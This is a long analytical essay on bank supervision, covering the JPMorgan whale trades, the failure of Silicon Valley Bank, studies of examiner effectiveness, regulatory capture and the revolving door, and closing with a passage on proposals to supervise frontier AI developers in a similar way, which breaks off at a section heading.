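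Another of the bank's measures gave a much better warning. In February it projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's news summary *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*.

About 65 of the OCC's examiners were working inside JPMorgan at the time. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) gives the fullest account of what they knew, based on more than 50 interviews and 90,000 documents. The bank disclosed the breached limits and the new model to the OCC in routine reports in January, but examiners didn't follow up on either. They also didn't follow up when some later reports left out data on the office's performance. The OCC learned how large the trades were from the newspapers in April. At first it accepted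 the bank's reassurances, and it began a thorough inquiry only in May, when JPMorgan announced a $2 billion loss. In 2010 examiners had told the office to document its investment decisions better, but the OCC never made sure that it did.

The subcommittee also concluded that JPMorgan had misled its regulators, so the case doesn't fully test what access can achieve when a bank is honest. In 2013 American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million. But the OCC didn't need secret documents to ask why a risk measure had halved while the portfolio was growing. Examiners had the legal power to demand the model, but nobody thought to ask about it.

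### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021. By the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits by value were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry.

The bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. Tarullo gives the average duration of its securities as 6.2 years, so they would lose roughly 6.2% of their value for each percentage point rise in rates. On $100 billion of bonds, a two-point rise would cost about $12 billion. Banks of SVB's size could leave such losses out of their regulatory capital until they sold the bonds, so SVB appeared to have plenty of capital. It reported equity of about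 $15 billion at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity would have been about negative $3 billion.

The chronology below comes from the 2023 *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* by the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog.

| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits came mainly from venture capital and private equity firms, and could leave at short notice | Issued a matter requiring attention, but gave liquidity the best rating, 1 |
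| February 2021 | Three urgent weaknesses in the bank's information technology | Considered a lower management rating and a private agreement with the bank, then dropped both |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in the bank's liquidity stress tests and its plan for emergency funding | Proposed a lower liquidity rating, then put off the year's ratings by six months |
| June 2022 | SVB had some of the largest unrealised bond losses of any bank | Surveillance staff in Washington put it on a watch list, but its examiners didn't change their focus |
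| August 2022 | The board wasn't overseeing risk effectively | Cut the composite and management ratings from 2 to 3, and liquidity from 1 to 2 |
| November 2022 | The bank's simulations of interest rate risk were unreliable | Told the bank, but left the lower rating for market risk until early 2023 |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110% of capital by the previous September | Staff presented SVB to the Federal Reserve's governors as an example of a bank at risk |

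Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in one day in March 2023. By the next day they had asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank. Supervisors still rated its liquidity 2, or satisfactory.

Examiners had ample access. Between 2018 and the failure, they began more than 40 examinations of the bank and its parent company and met the required schedule. Their files covered the bank's deposits, its bonds and the flaws in its risk management. They seem to have had more trouble working out how these facts fitted together and acting on them.

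Part of the trouble was how the Federal Reserve used its examiners' time. It used a statistical tool designed for small banks to estimate how many hours they should spend on SVB. The estimate for 2019 was 3,920 hours on the risk of bad loans and 50 on liquidity. Examiners spent more time on the bank overall than the tool's estimates, but their total fell from 7,919 hours in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020 while the bank was growing fast. During the pandemic the Federal Reserve classed SVB as low risk, because its customers were technology companies rather than hotels or restaurants, and cancelled five planned examinations.

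More examiner hours didn't solve the problem at SVB. The bank moved to the Federal Reserve's programme for large banks in 2021, and examiners spent 24,719 hours on it in 2022. The new team wanted to cut its ratings, but the previous team had given it good ones only four months earlier, so officials waited to collect more evidence. When they finally cut the ratings in August 2022, they wrote that the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed securities were reassuring. The securities were very unlikely to default, but their price could still fall, and the bank would have to take the loss if it had to sell them to repay depositors.

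### How SVB made its models look better

SVB also had internal models that showed it was taking too much risk. According to Tarullo, when the results were bad, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour. In April 2022 it assumed that depositors would keep their money at the bank for longer than it had assumed before.

For example, a simplified bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of five years, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose about $5 billion. But cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, as long as depositors don't leave. If the bank assumes that its deposits have a duration of three years, they offset $2.7 billion of the loss, and equity falls by $2.3 billion. If it assumes five years, they offset $4.5 billion, and equity falls by only $0.5 billion. The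 bank looks much safer under the second assumption, but it owns the same bonds and has the same depositors, who could still leave, as SVB's did.

The liquidity models had a similar problem. In July 2022 SVB's own stress test showed that it lacked the cash and easily sold assets that a new rule required it to hold to cover 30 days of withdrawals. Managers said the shortfall was "operational" rather than real. Supervisors may have accepted this, and they took no action.

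Tarullo thinks the change of assumptions was about as clear a warning as a supervisor could get. Examiners were reviewing SVB's model risk management that summer. They finished in August 2022 with no findings, so they didn't write a report. Three months later they told the bank that its interest rate simulations were unreliable. The earlier review may have looked at other models, but the sequence is a reason to doubt that inspecting a bank's procedures will reveal whether its models are right.

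JPMorgan and SVB had different kinds of trouble, but in both cases the bank replaced a model, or its assumptions, after getting a result it didn't like. An examiner can catch this without the source code if she has the old version's results for the same portfolio, which are easy to request.

### The released files and what reviews leave out

The Federal Reserve (2023) published many of SVB's supervisory letters and ratings with its review of the bank's failure, because it thought the exceptional events made releasing them in the public interest. Publishing them was very unusual, since such material is normally CSI. Staff who hadn't supervised SVB wrote the review in under seven weeks, with full access to records and internal messages. They warned that they were writing with hindsight and that a longer investigation might reach different conclusions.

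The FDIC supervised the two other large banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, and published reviews but not the underlying documents. The SVB release is weak evidence on whether publishing such files is dangerous, because the bank had already failed and could no longer suffer a run.

Since 1991, the law has also required a review when a bank failure causes a "material" loss to the deposit insurance fund. The inspector general of the bank's federal regulator must explain the loss, review the agency's supervision and recommend changes. A loss is now material if it exceeds $50 million. The FDIC estimated in May 2023 that SVB's failure had cost the fund $16.1 billion. JPMorgan's trading loss didn't trigger a review, because the bank stayed open and made a profit that year.

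These material loss reviews are the public's main regular source on how examiners behaved, but most cover small banks, because governments have usually rescued large ones or found buyers for them. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail, didn't cost the insurance fund anything in 2008 because JPMorgan took over its deposits. The 2023 reviews were therefore close to the first detailed look at how examiners supervise bigger banks, though not the biggest.

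Even these reviews contain few details of the conversations in which supervisors decide whether to escalate a problem, so a reader often can't tell whether an examiner failed to see a danger or saw it and lost an argument with a superior. Tarullo adds that reviewers choose which facts to report, and that an agency may want to protect some of its people or offices, or to blame others.

Investigators with full access to the same files partly disagreed about SVB. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but admitted that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". According to KQED, a public broadcaster, it also blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision and rule changes in 2019 that had exempted many banks from the strictest scrutiny. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, had replaced the official who oversaw those changes.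 The law firm Davis Polk argues that the inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff. On the firm's reading, he blamed the 2019 changes for weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and he didn't blame a softer culture at all.

The Federal Reserve OIG describes officials who believed they were supposed to go easier on banks below $100 billion after Congress loosened the law in 2018. The disagreement is partly about whether to blame the officials who set this approach or the examiners who followed it. Neither account suggests that examiners needed more legal power to see inside the bank.

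### Studies of many banks

Case studies of failures can't show how many banks supervisors saved. To estimate that, economists compare banks that got more supervision with similar banks that got less. But supervisors spend more time on risky banks, which are more likely to fail anyway, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) found a way around this problem. The Federal Reserve's records of examiners' time show that the largest banks in each of its regional districts get extra attention. A bank might be among the five largest in one district, while a bank of the same size and type ranks much lower in another. The researchers matched top-five banks with similar, lower-ranked banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and downturns in the industry hurt them less.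 They didn't grow more slowly or make less profit.

This is good evidence that supervisors' attention reduces ordinary risk at little cost to the bank. But the matching can't remove every difference between districts, and a study of average risk is weaker evidence on whether supervisors would catch a rare disaster. Loans weren't SVB's main problem, and supervisors were giving it far more attention in 2022 than in earlier years.

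João Granja and Christian Leuz (2024) studied what happened after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011. The office had overseen savings banks, including Washington Mutual, and its banks moved to other agencies that supervised them more strictly. Their small business lending then rose by about 10%. The researchers think the stricter supervisors made the banks fix weak management and lending practices. This result is evidence against the complaint that tough supervision reduces lending, but the study did not measure whether it prevents bank failures.

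A regulator's move in 1983 gives more direct evidence about the effect of losing examiners. That year a regional regulator of savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff didn't go with it. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that institutions in the region then took more risk and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. The move wasn't a response to rising risk at those institutions, so the loss of examiners probably caused the change.

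Mehdi Beyhaghi, Jiyoung Chae, Filippo Curti and Jeffrey Gerlach used confidential supervisory data on American bank holding companies in their January 2026 paper on supervision as "information production". They found that examiners were stricter after periods of stress and more permissive during expansions. This pattern is poorly suited to preventing a crisis, because banks make many of their worst loans in good times. Supervision could therefore lower risk on average, as the other studies suggest, and still be weakest when risk is building.

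Tarullo thinks this work as a whole shows that supervision has made banks safer, though he notes that the studies address different questions and don't all agree. He also points out that most of the researchers work for a federal bank agency, which is how they get access to ratings and other confidential data. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser were all at the New York Fed. An outside economist can't get the data to rerun the calculations, and an agency might be less willing to help with research likely to embarrass it. The agency ties don't make the results wrong, and some of the studies have appeared in leading academic journals. Granja and Leuz, who are university professors, also reached a broadly favourable conclusion, which gives some reassurance.

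### Why Tarullo expects more failures

Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation from 2009 to 2017, thinks supervision is usually fairly effective. But he argued in 2026 that it will still fail badly from time to time, even when the people in charge want it to be strict. The weaknesses at the three banks that failed in 2023 lasted for several years, under agency leaders appointed by both parties.

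He gives several reasons. Few people push for strict supervision while the economy is doing well, because borrowers want credit and insured depositors have nothing to lose. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties attacked it at a hearing that September. More than 500 banks failed in the crisis that followed, many of them after heavy losses on those loans.

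Supervising large banks has also become harder. The combined assets of the five largest American banking groups grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, and their trading assets grew even faster. Over roughly the same period, the number of OCC examiners rose by only about 27%. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to spot hidden risks that the rules fail to contain.

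Tarullo argues that leaders who try to be strict can't watch every examiner, so they set priorities, which grow into a long checklist over the years. An examiner who works through the list has done what her superiors asked. If she spends a month on something else, she neglects an official priority and risks having her concern dismissed. If the bank finds out that her agency didn't back her, it may take her less seriously afterwards. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank's failure is a remote possibility, while the damage to a career from ignoring the leadership's priorities is immediate. Adding another item to the list may therefore leave examiners with less time to notice a new kind of danger.

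This account is plausible but only partly fits SVB. By June 2022 the bank was on an official watch list and the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had singled out its bond losses, so the danger wasn't new or hidden by then. The delays fit better with Tarullo's related point that supervisors avoid proposing action their superiors might reject, and with the evidence that SVB's examiners thought they needed more proof before they could lower a rating.

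Tarullo also explains why the failures might give too harsh a picture. Outsiders don't see the successes, and a decision that was difficult and reasonable at the time can look foolish in hindsight. He still thinks the failure of three of the country's 25 or so largest banks within two months suggests that supervision isn't effective enough. The three failures weren't independent, however. Rising interest rates hurt many banks at once, and Tarullo thinks First Republic might have survived if the other two hadn't failed first. The absence of failures can mislead as well. No insured American bank failed in 2021 or 2022, when SVB bought many of its bonds and then ran up its losses.

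His preferred reform is to have an AI system read banks' financial data, their communications and the agencies' confidential files, and flag possible problems that examiners would have to investigate. Career worries or a supervisor's rejection wouldn't deter an AI system from raising concerns. But he notes that one of the Federal Reserve's existing models had indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB and nobody followed up. Another warning would have made no difference unless someone had to respond to it. He therefore wants examiners to record what they concluded about each flag, and their superiors to record whether they agreed, so that later reviewers could see who made each decision.

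## Capture, overreach and the difficulty of checking supervisors

Tarullo's explanation of why supervision fails assumes that examiners want to catch a bank's problems but that their agencies' habits hinder them. A less charitable explanation is regulatory capture, in which overseers come to serve the firms they oversee. Banks have the opposite complaint, that examiners make arbitrary demands and answer to nobody. Because supervisory files are confidential, outsiders struggle to confirm or dismiss either charge.

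### Two kinds of capture

In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how the OCC guards against capture. GAO defines capture as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of something the interested parties did. Under this definition, an agency that is lenient with banks because its leaders believe in light oversight isn't captured, though the banks may benefit just as much.

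Material capture works through money and jobs. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank one day has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody there has ever mentioned a job. Cultural capture happens when regulators come to share the outlook of the industry they supervise. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, see as having higher status, or know personally. An examiner who spends years in a bank's offices, among better-paid people with similar degrees, may come to see its risks as the bank's managers do.

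Cultural capture is the harder of the two to prove, because no money changes hands and the examiner may not notice it happening. It also looks like ordinary persuasion, since an examiner who accepts a bank's explanation for a bad result may have done so because the explanation was right.

### How a finding can disappear

Suppose an examiner concludes that the bank in the car-loan example neglected its model, and drafts a matter requiring attention (MRA). The standard for an MRA leaves room for judgement, so a reasonable colleague could disagree with her. She discusses the draft with the bank's managers, whom she has known for three years, and they tell her they are already fixing the problem. One of them also calls her boss's boss. The final letter omits the MRA. The bank has no reason to complain, and almost nobody outside the agency is allowed to read the file.

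GAO's review showed how this could happen at the OCC. Of the 69 large-bank staff it interviewed, 67 said they met bank officials regularly during examinations. Nearly half held a "pre-exit conference" to go over their findings with the bank before issuing them, a step that wasn't part of the OCC's formal guidance. Six said that what they heard there could change the findings. Staff also described bankers bypassing them to appeal to senior executives at the agency, and six said that some executives dealt with the bank directly and might not tell the examination team.

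GAO then read the files from three examinations. In two of them, staff had proposed MRAs that didn't appear in the final letter, and the files contained no explanation of how the team decided to drop them. One letter was the ninth draft. The earlier drafts no longer existed because the OCC required its teams to delete them, along with any working papers that didn't support the final conclusions.

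Three files are too few to show how often this happened, and dropping a matter requiring attention (MRA) can be the right decision. In one of the two cases, the bank had started to fix the problem and another federal agency planned to look at it later that year. But the file would have looked much the same whether the team was captured or had good reasons for its decision.

### Examiners who rate the same bank differently

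The best statistical evidence on lenient supervisors comes from a rule that makes state and federal examiners take turns. Congress wanted to spare state-chartered banks from two examinations a year, so since the mid-1990s many of them have alternated between state and federal examinations, 12 or 18 months apart.

Federal and state examiners take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule, whatever its condition, so researchers can compare their ratings fairly. Without this rotation, an agency that gave worse ratings might just be supervising worse banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the CAMELS ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners were more likely to raise them again.

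In the April 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that the gap between federal and state ratings was widest for the management score, where examiners have the most discretion. Their data cover examinations from 1996 to 2010. They found that a bank was more likely to get into serious trouble if its federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that difference raised the likelihood by about 40%. This suggests that state examiners were too soft, and not just that federal examiners were too hard. Tougher federal examinations were not associated with slower growth in new loans, at least in the short run.

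The researchers are cautious about claiming causation, since states with lenient supervisors may differ in other ways. It is also unclear how many bank failures are too many, because a system in which no bank ever got into trouble would probably be lending too little.

The evidence points to causes other than capture for the soft ratings. State examiners were softest when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of the difference between states than anything else the researchers tested. State agencies with less money and fewer trained staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had written in the abstract of an earlier draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* that industry capture could explain some of the differences, but they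 later changed their conclusion.

A state official may hesitate to put pressure on the only bank in a struggling town out of concern for the town. That wouldn't be capture under GAO's definition. But the bank still gets the same lenient rating that a captured official would give it, and if it fails, the federal deposit insurance fund pays most of the cost.

### The revolving door

Another way to look for material capture is to follow regulators' careers. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi did this in 2014, using a large sample of CVs that current and former bank regulators had posted publicly to test two explanations of why banks hire regulators. One is that a job is a reward for going easy, in which case more regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is lax. The other is that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when enforcement is strict.

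"The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and that more people also joined the agencies at those times. The departures fit the theory that regulators gain expertise banks will pay for better than the theory that they go easy on banks in return for jobs. The revolving door can still do harm. If examiners' pay outside government depends on how hard the rules are to understand, they have some reason to prefer complicated rules. The agencies also lost staff to banks mostly during booms, when risk tends to build up.

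In a 2017 paper, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that measures of a financial firm's risk tended to fall after it hired a former regulator, as one would expect if the hire was meant to improve the firm's controls. But a firm that had already decided to become more careful might hire a former regulator as part of that effort, so the hire may not have caused the fall.

Neither study can rule out individual cases, because both rely on public information, such as formal enforcement actions, and an examiner can most easily favour a bank by leaving out a private criticism. According to GAO, 86 departing OCC employees told the OCC from 2015 to 2017 that they were going to a bank or a related company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials who contacted them, sometimes the chief executive. The other 27 had found it by searching online.

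### The New York Fed

Most of what the public knows about cultural capture comes from the New York Fed, which supervises several of the largest American banking groups. In 2009 its president, Bill Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim could ask staff whatever he liked. His report described a culture in which people were afraid to speak up, long efforts to reach consensus watered down criticisms, and supervisors deferred too much to banks. One employee told him he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people willing to disagree. He wrote the report for internal use, and it became public through the commission that investigated the crisis.

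Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired afterwards. It placed her at Goldman Sachs in autumn 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In one, supervisors discussed a deal in which Goldman would be paid a fee to hold shares for Santander, a Spanish bank, making Santander's capital look stronger to European regulators. The senior supervisor thought the deal was legal but shady. His team nevertheless questioned Goldman gently, and afterwards one colleague suggested reassuring the firm that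 the questions weren't meant as criticism, so that it would keep telling the supervisors about such deals.

That remark is better evidence than the dispute over Segarra's dismissal because it shows how good access can make supervisors timid. The team relied on Goldman to volunteer information and didn't want to discourage the bank from doing so. But the excerpts are a small part of the recordings, and Segarra chose when to record. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and reasonable people could disagree on whether Goldman's existing policies were good enough.

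Segarra sued under the law that protects people who report violations to bank agencies, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014. The guidance on which she had based her finding was advisory, so a bank could fall short of it without breaking any law. Examiners can criticise lawful conduct, but the law therefore didn't protect her for doing so. The public heard about the case only because she gave reporters material that the Federal Reserve treats as confidential.

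In the other New York Fed case of 2014, the leak went to a bank. Rohit Bansal had examined banks for the New York Fed before he joined Goldman that summer to advise banks. A former colleague, Jason Gross, sent him confidential documents, including some about a bank that Bansal had once overseen and that Goldman was now advising. According to New York's state regulator, Goldman assigned him to work for that bank even though the New York Fed had told him not to do so until early 2015.

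Goldman dismissed Bansal and his supervisor and reported the matter. It paid New York State $50 million in 2015 and the Federal Reserve $36.3 million in 2016. The Federal Reserve said that Goldman staff had been using confidential supervisory information to win business since at least 2012. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation, community service and small fines, but no prison time. Publishing the documents would have broken the same rules, but Goldman's staff could use them quietly for private gain without the knowledge of the shareholders and depositors of the banks concerned.

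### The banks' complaint

Bankers believe secrecy protects bad examiners more than it protects banks. If an examiner makes a foolish demand, the bank can't publish it, and it usually can't ask other banks whether their examiners have demanded the same thing. The OCC's 2026 proposal to let trade associations pool findings is partly a response to this.

Since 1994, federal law has required each federal banking agency to offer banks an independent appeal within the agency and to protect those that use it from retaliation. The legal scholar Julie Andersen Hill studied the system and found that banks rarely appealed. An invented example shows part of the reason. An examiner tells a bank to rebuild a reporting system for $2 million, which the bank thinks is pointless. An appeal would cost $300,000 and has a 20% chance of succeeding, so on average it saves $400,000 and leaves the bank $100,000 better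 off. But if the bank also needs approval for a merger worth $10 million to it, fearing a 1% chance that an offended supervisor would block the merger is enough to wipe out that gain, even if she would never retaliate.

Courts do little to check supervisors, because most supervisory criticism isn't a final order that a bank could challenge, and judges are reluctant to second-guess an examiner's opinion of a bank's managers. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to treat CAMELS ratings as entirely beyond review, but suits over ratings are still rare. Conti-Brown and Vanatta expect supervision to become more important now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that might lose in court over a new rule could press banks privately instead.

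Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in 2020 that this kind of discretion "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". He held as a matter of principle that people should know the rules they live under and be able to contest a decision before someone who didn't make it. Partly to meet this complaint, the FDIC moved in 2025 to transfer appeals from a committee of its own senior officials to a separate office.

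The complaint would be stronger if banks could show how common such demands are, but secrecy makes that difficult. Banks also aren't impartial. GAO heard that some bankers received bonuses for avoiding matters requiring attention (MRAs) and enforcement actions, and a manager who has just lost a bonus may well think a criticism trivial. The studies of many banks don't show that tough supervision does much damage to lending, but they measure averages, which can miss the harm a pointless demand does to an individual bank.

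Complaints of capture and overreach can both be true of the same supervisor. For example, an examiner could excuse a dangerous bond portfolio while insisting that the bank keep better meeting minutes. Tarullo thinks the checklists that distract examiners from new dangers can also burden banks with unnecessary demands.

### Secret discretion and politics

The president appoints the heads of all three federal bank agencies, and an examiner can press a bank to drop a customer without anyone issuing a rule. Critics have accused both Democrats and Republicans of using this power for political ends.

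In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that processed payments for merchants the department suspected of fraud. The FDIC had published a list of high-risk merchants that included payday lenders and gun dealers as well as Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders sued, saying officials were pressing banks to close their accounts, and the FDIC settled with them in 2019.

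The same argument arose when the FDIC wrote to about two dozen banks in 2022 and 2023, asking them to pause or hold back plans for crypto products. When researchers working for the crypto exchange Coinbase requested the letters under the Freedom of Information Act, the FDIC withheld them, relying partly on Exemption 8, and released them only after a lawsuit. Coinbase saw the letters as part of a campaign to cut its industry off from banking. The FDIC had good reason to worry, because two banks with many crypto customers suffered runs in March 2023, but it could have defended the letters more easily if it had announced and explained a public policy.

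An executive order of August 2025 told the banking agencies to stop considering "reputation risk", meaning the harm to a bank from bad publicity about its customers, and to look for banks that had closed accounts for political or religious reasons. The first instruction reduces examiners' discretion by removing a vague ground for criticism, but the second increases it by giving them a new kind of misconduct to look for.

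Leaders can also change supervision by cutting its staff. Tarullo cites press reports that the Federal Reserve planned in October 2025 to reduce its supervision staff by 30%, and that the OCC was cutting jobs too. The FDIC planned to shrink its workforce by about a fifth. Officials defend the cuts as part of a shift in focus from paperwork to serious financial risks. Tarullo expects supervision to fail under leaders who take a light touch and cut its resources this sharply. One regulator's 1983 move from Little Rock to Dallas, in which it lost most of its staff, is evidence for his view. Jeremy Kress, a legal scholar, had already written of a "war on supervision" during Trump's first term.

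Lighter regulation doesn't have to be the result of capture. Voters may elect a president who promises it, and the banks may have done nothing improper to get it. But voters can't read examination reports to judge the result, and the first visible sign of a mistake might be a bank failure several years later.

### What the agencies have tried

Most remedies for capture try to limit how long an examiner deals with one bank, or what she can gain from it. The table shows how the OCC's rules compared with its practice in 2019, according to GAO.

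| Remedy | The OCC's rule | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The lead examiner moves to another bank every 5 years; team leaders change posts every 10 | The policy covered 23% of large-bank staff, and a team leader could take a new post at the same bank |
| Cooling-off period | A senior examiner can't take pay for a year from a bank she oversaw for two or more of her last 12 months | Most examiners are free to go, and a senior one can join a different bank at once |
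| Review of past work | If an examiner joins a bank she recently examined, a colleague checks her work there | The procedures dated from 1999, and three leavers who had worked on their new employer within a year got no review |
| Recusal | Staff with a financial or family tie to a bank stay off its examinations | Managers didn't have to check for conflicts when they assigned staff |

Congress created the cooling-off period in 2004 after Senate investigators looked into Riggs Bank in Washington, which had hidden money for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. They reported that the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs had recommended against a formal order and had kept papers about Pinochet's accounts out of the agency's electronic files. He then went to work for the bank. He denied wrongdoing. The new law would have delayed his move by a year, but examiners can still look forward to jobs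 at other banks.

Longer bans would close that gap, but GAO warns that too many restrictions shrink the pool of people willing to work as examiners, and the agencies already struggle to hire people who understand large banks. Rotation also has a drawback, because a newcomer knows less about the bank than her predecessor did and at first depends more on what its managers tell her. At Silicon Valley Bank, the new team delayed a downgrade because it was reluctant to overturn its predecessors' good ratings.

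The review of past work had a deeper flaw, because the OCC had required staff to delete drafts and papers that didn't support the examiner's decisions. The colleague was supposed to judge whether those decisions had been too lenient toward the bank, but if the examiner had talked her team out of a criticism, the evidence might already have been deleted. Only one of the 16 reviews from 2015 to 2017 raised a possible ethics violation, which could mean that capture was rare or that the reviews couldn't detect it.

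In a horizontal examination, one team looks at the same issue at many banks at once, such as how each validates its credit models. A bank that has been getting unusually gentle treatment should stand out, and so should one whose examiner has been asking for things no other bank has to do. This is the only one of these measures that clearly helps with both capture and overreach. It won't catch a mistake that the whole agency shares, such as the belief that government-backed bonds are safe to hold in any quantity.

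The evidence is mixed on whether using several agencies guards against capture. Agarwal and colleagues found that when banks moved from simultaneous state and federal oversight to alternating between the two, their ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and savings institutions, because the more lenient supervisor diluted the work of the stricter one.

Outside reviewers can notice problems that insiders no longer see. In 2013, at the OCC's request, an international team reviewed the agency and recommended moving examiners out of banks' buildings where practicable, because they could become too familiar with the managers. The OCC started to do so but reversed the decision in 2017, saying it wasn't practical. The agency's risk committee didn't formally analyse how the reversal might affect the risk of capture. The two measures it used to track that risk at the time were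 whether examiners had rotated on schedule and how favourable the agency's press coverage was.

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve hadn't finished its framework for managing the risk of capture, although some of its regional banks kept better records than the OCC. One required a note-taker to record any disagreement at meetings where examiners settled their findings. According to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020), GAO later found that the FDIC had no process for asking departing examiners where they were going to work, so it couldn't easily tell whose past work to check.

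GAO made nine recommendations to the OCC in 2019, and the OCC disagreed with five. It argued that documenting internal deliberations would leave examiners less time to supervise, and that several layers of review already protected against biased decisions. The first argument has some merit, since documentation does take time away from examining banks. The second is weaker, because the OCC deleted much of the evidence that the reviews had made any difference.

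The OCC at first resisted GAO's recommendations but later accepted most of them, and by 2026 GAO counted seven as implemented. OCC examiners must now record why a proposed matter requiring attention (MRA) was left out of the final letter. GAO had asked that examiners keep their drafts. It accepted the new requirement, along with stricter documentation standards and internal checks, as meeting that request, though it describes no new rule against deleting drafts.

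Two of GAO's recommendations to the OCC were still open. The OCC had disagreed that managers should have to check for conflicts of interest when they assign staff, saying that each employee was responsible for this. It planned to add recusal records to its staffing process anyway, but said in October 2024 that the project was late. It also still refused to track the informal recommendations that examiners make to banks, saying that banks don't have to follow them. Tracking them matters more now that the August 2026 rule leaves examiners to raise lesser weaknesses as optional observations. GAO argues that the agency needs a count of these suggestions to notice when an examiner has softened a serious criticism into one.

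## Proposals to oversee AI developers the way banks are supervised

Banking agencies examined banks for more than a century before they adopted most of their safeguards against regulatory capture. People who want similar oversight of AI developers can choose the safeguards before inspections begin. Since early 2025 they have proposed several designs, which differ over who would inspect the companies, what the inspectors could see, who would control the findings and who else would learn of them. Congress had enacted none of these designs by October 2026, though some weaker arrangements already exist.

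### Which companies would come under supervision

A bank can't open without a charter, so supervisors know whom to examine, but anyone with enough computers can train an AI model. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something close to a charter. The law would forbid developers to train a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. In an extreme case, the supervisor could revoke a developer's licence.

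Other proposals also use a developer's models to decide whether to cover it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would cover any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same threshold but would cover only developers that also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

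In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate companies rather than individual models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better when it had more time to work on a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that still beat many leading models at coding. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as training, such as whether to include the computing power a developer uses on a failed run that it restarts, or on having one model write training data for another.

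One proposal would, as an illustration, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Suppose one developer spends $1.5 billion a year and trains ten models that work together, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations for each. The spending test would cover this company, but a test of 10²⁶ operations for a single model would not. Thomas would let officials designate such a company individually if it had plainly arranged its affairs to evade the rules. Suppose a second developer spends $300 million in total and trains a single model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Thomas's and ARI's proposals would cover that company, but the spending test would not.

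Thomas and ARI want to eventually replace the operations count with a test of what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under supervision.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take finance as a precedent for their approach to overseeing AI developers. A drug company can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so the law can regulate each drug separately. But a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly, and they think AI developers resemble banks in this respect. A developer might let a foreign spy copy a valuable training method, or overlook an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and a rule about the properties of its models would address neither problem.

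A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that.

### Who would do the inspecting

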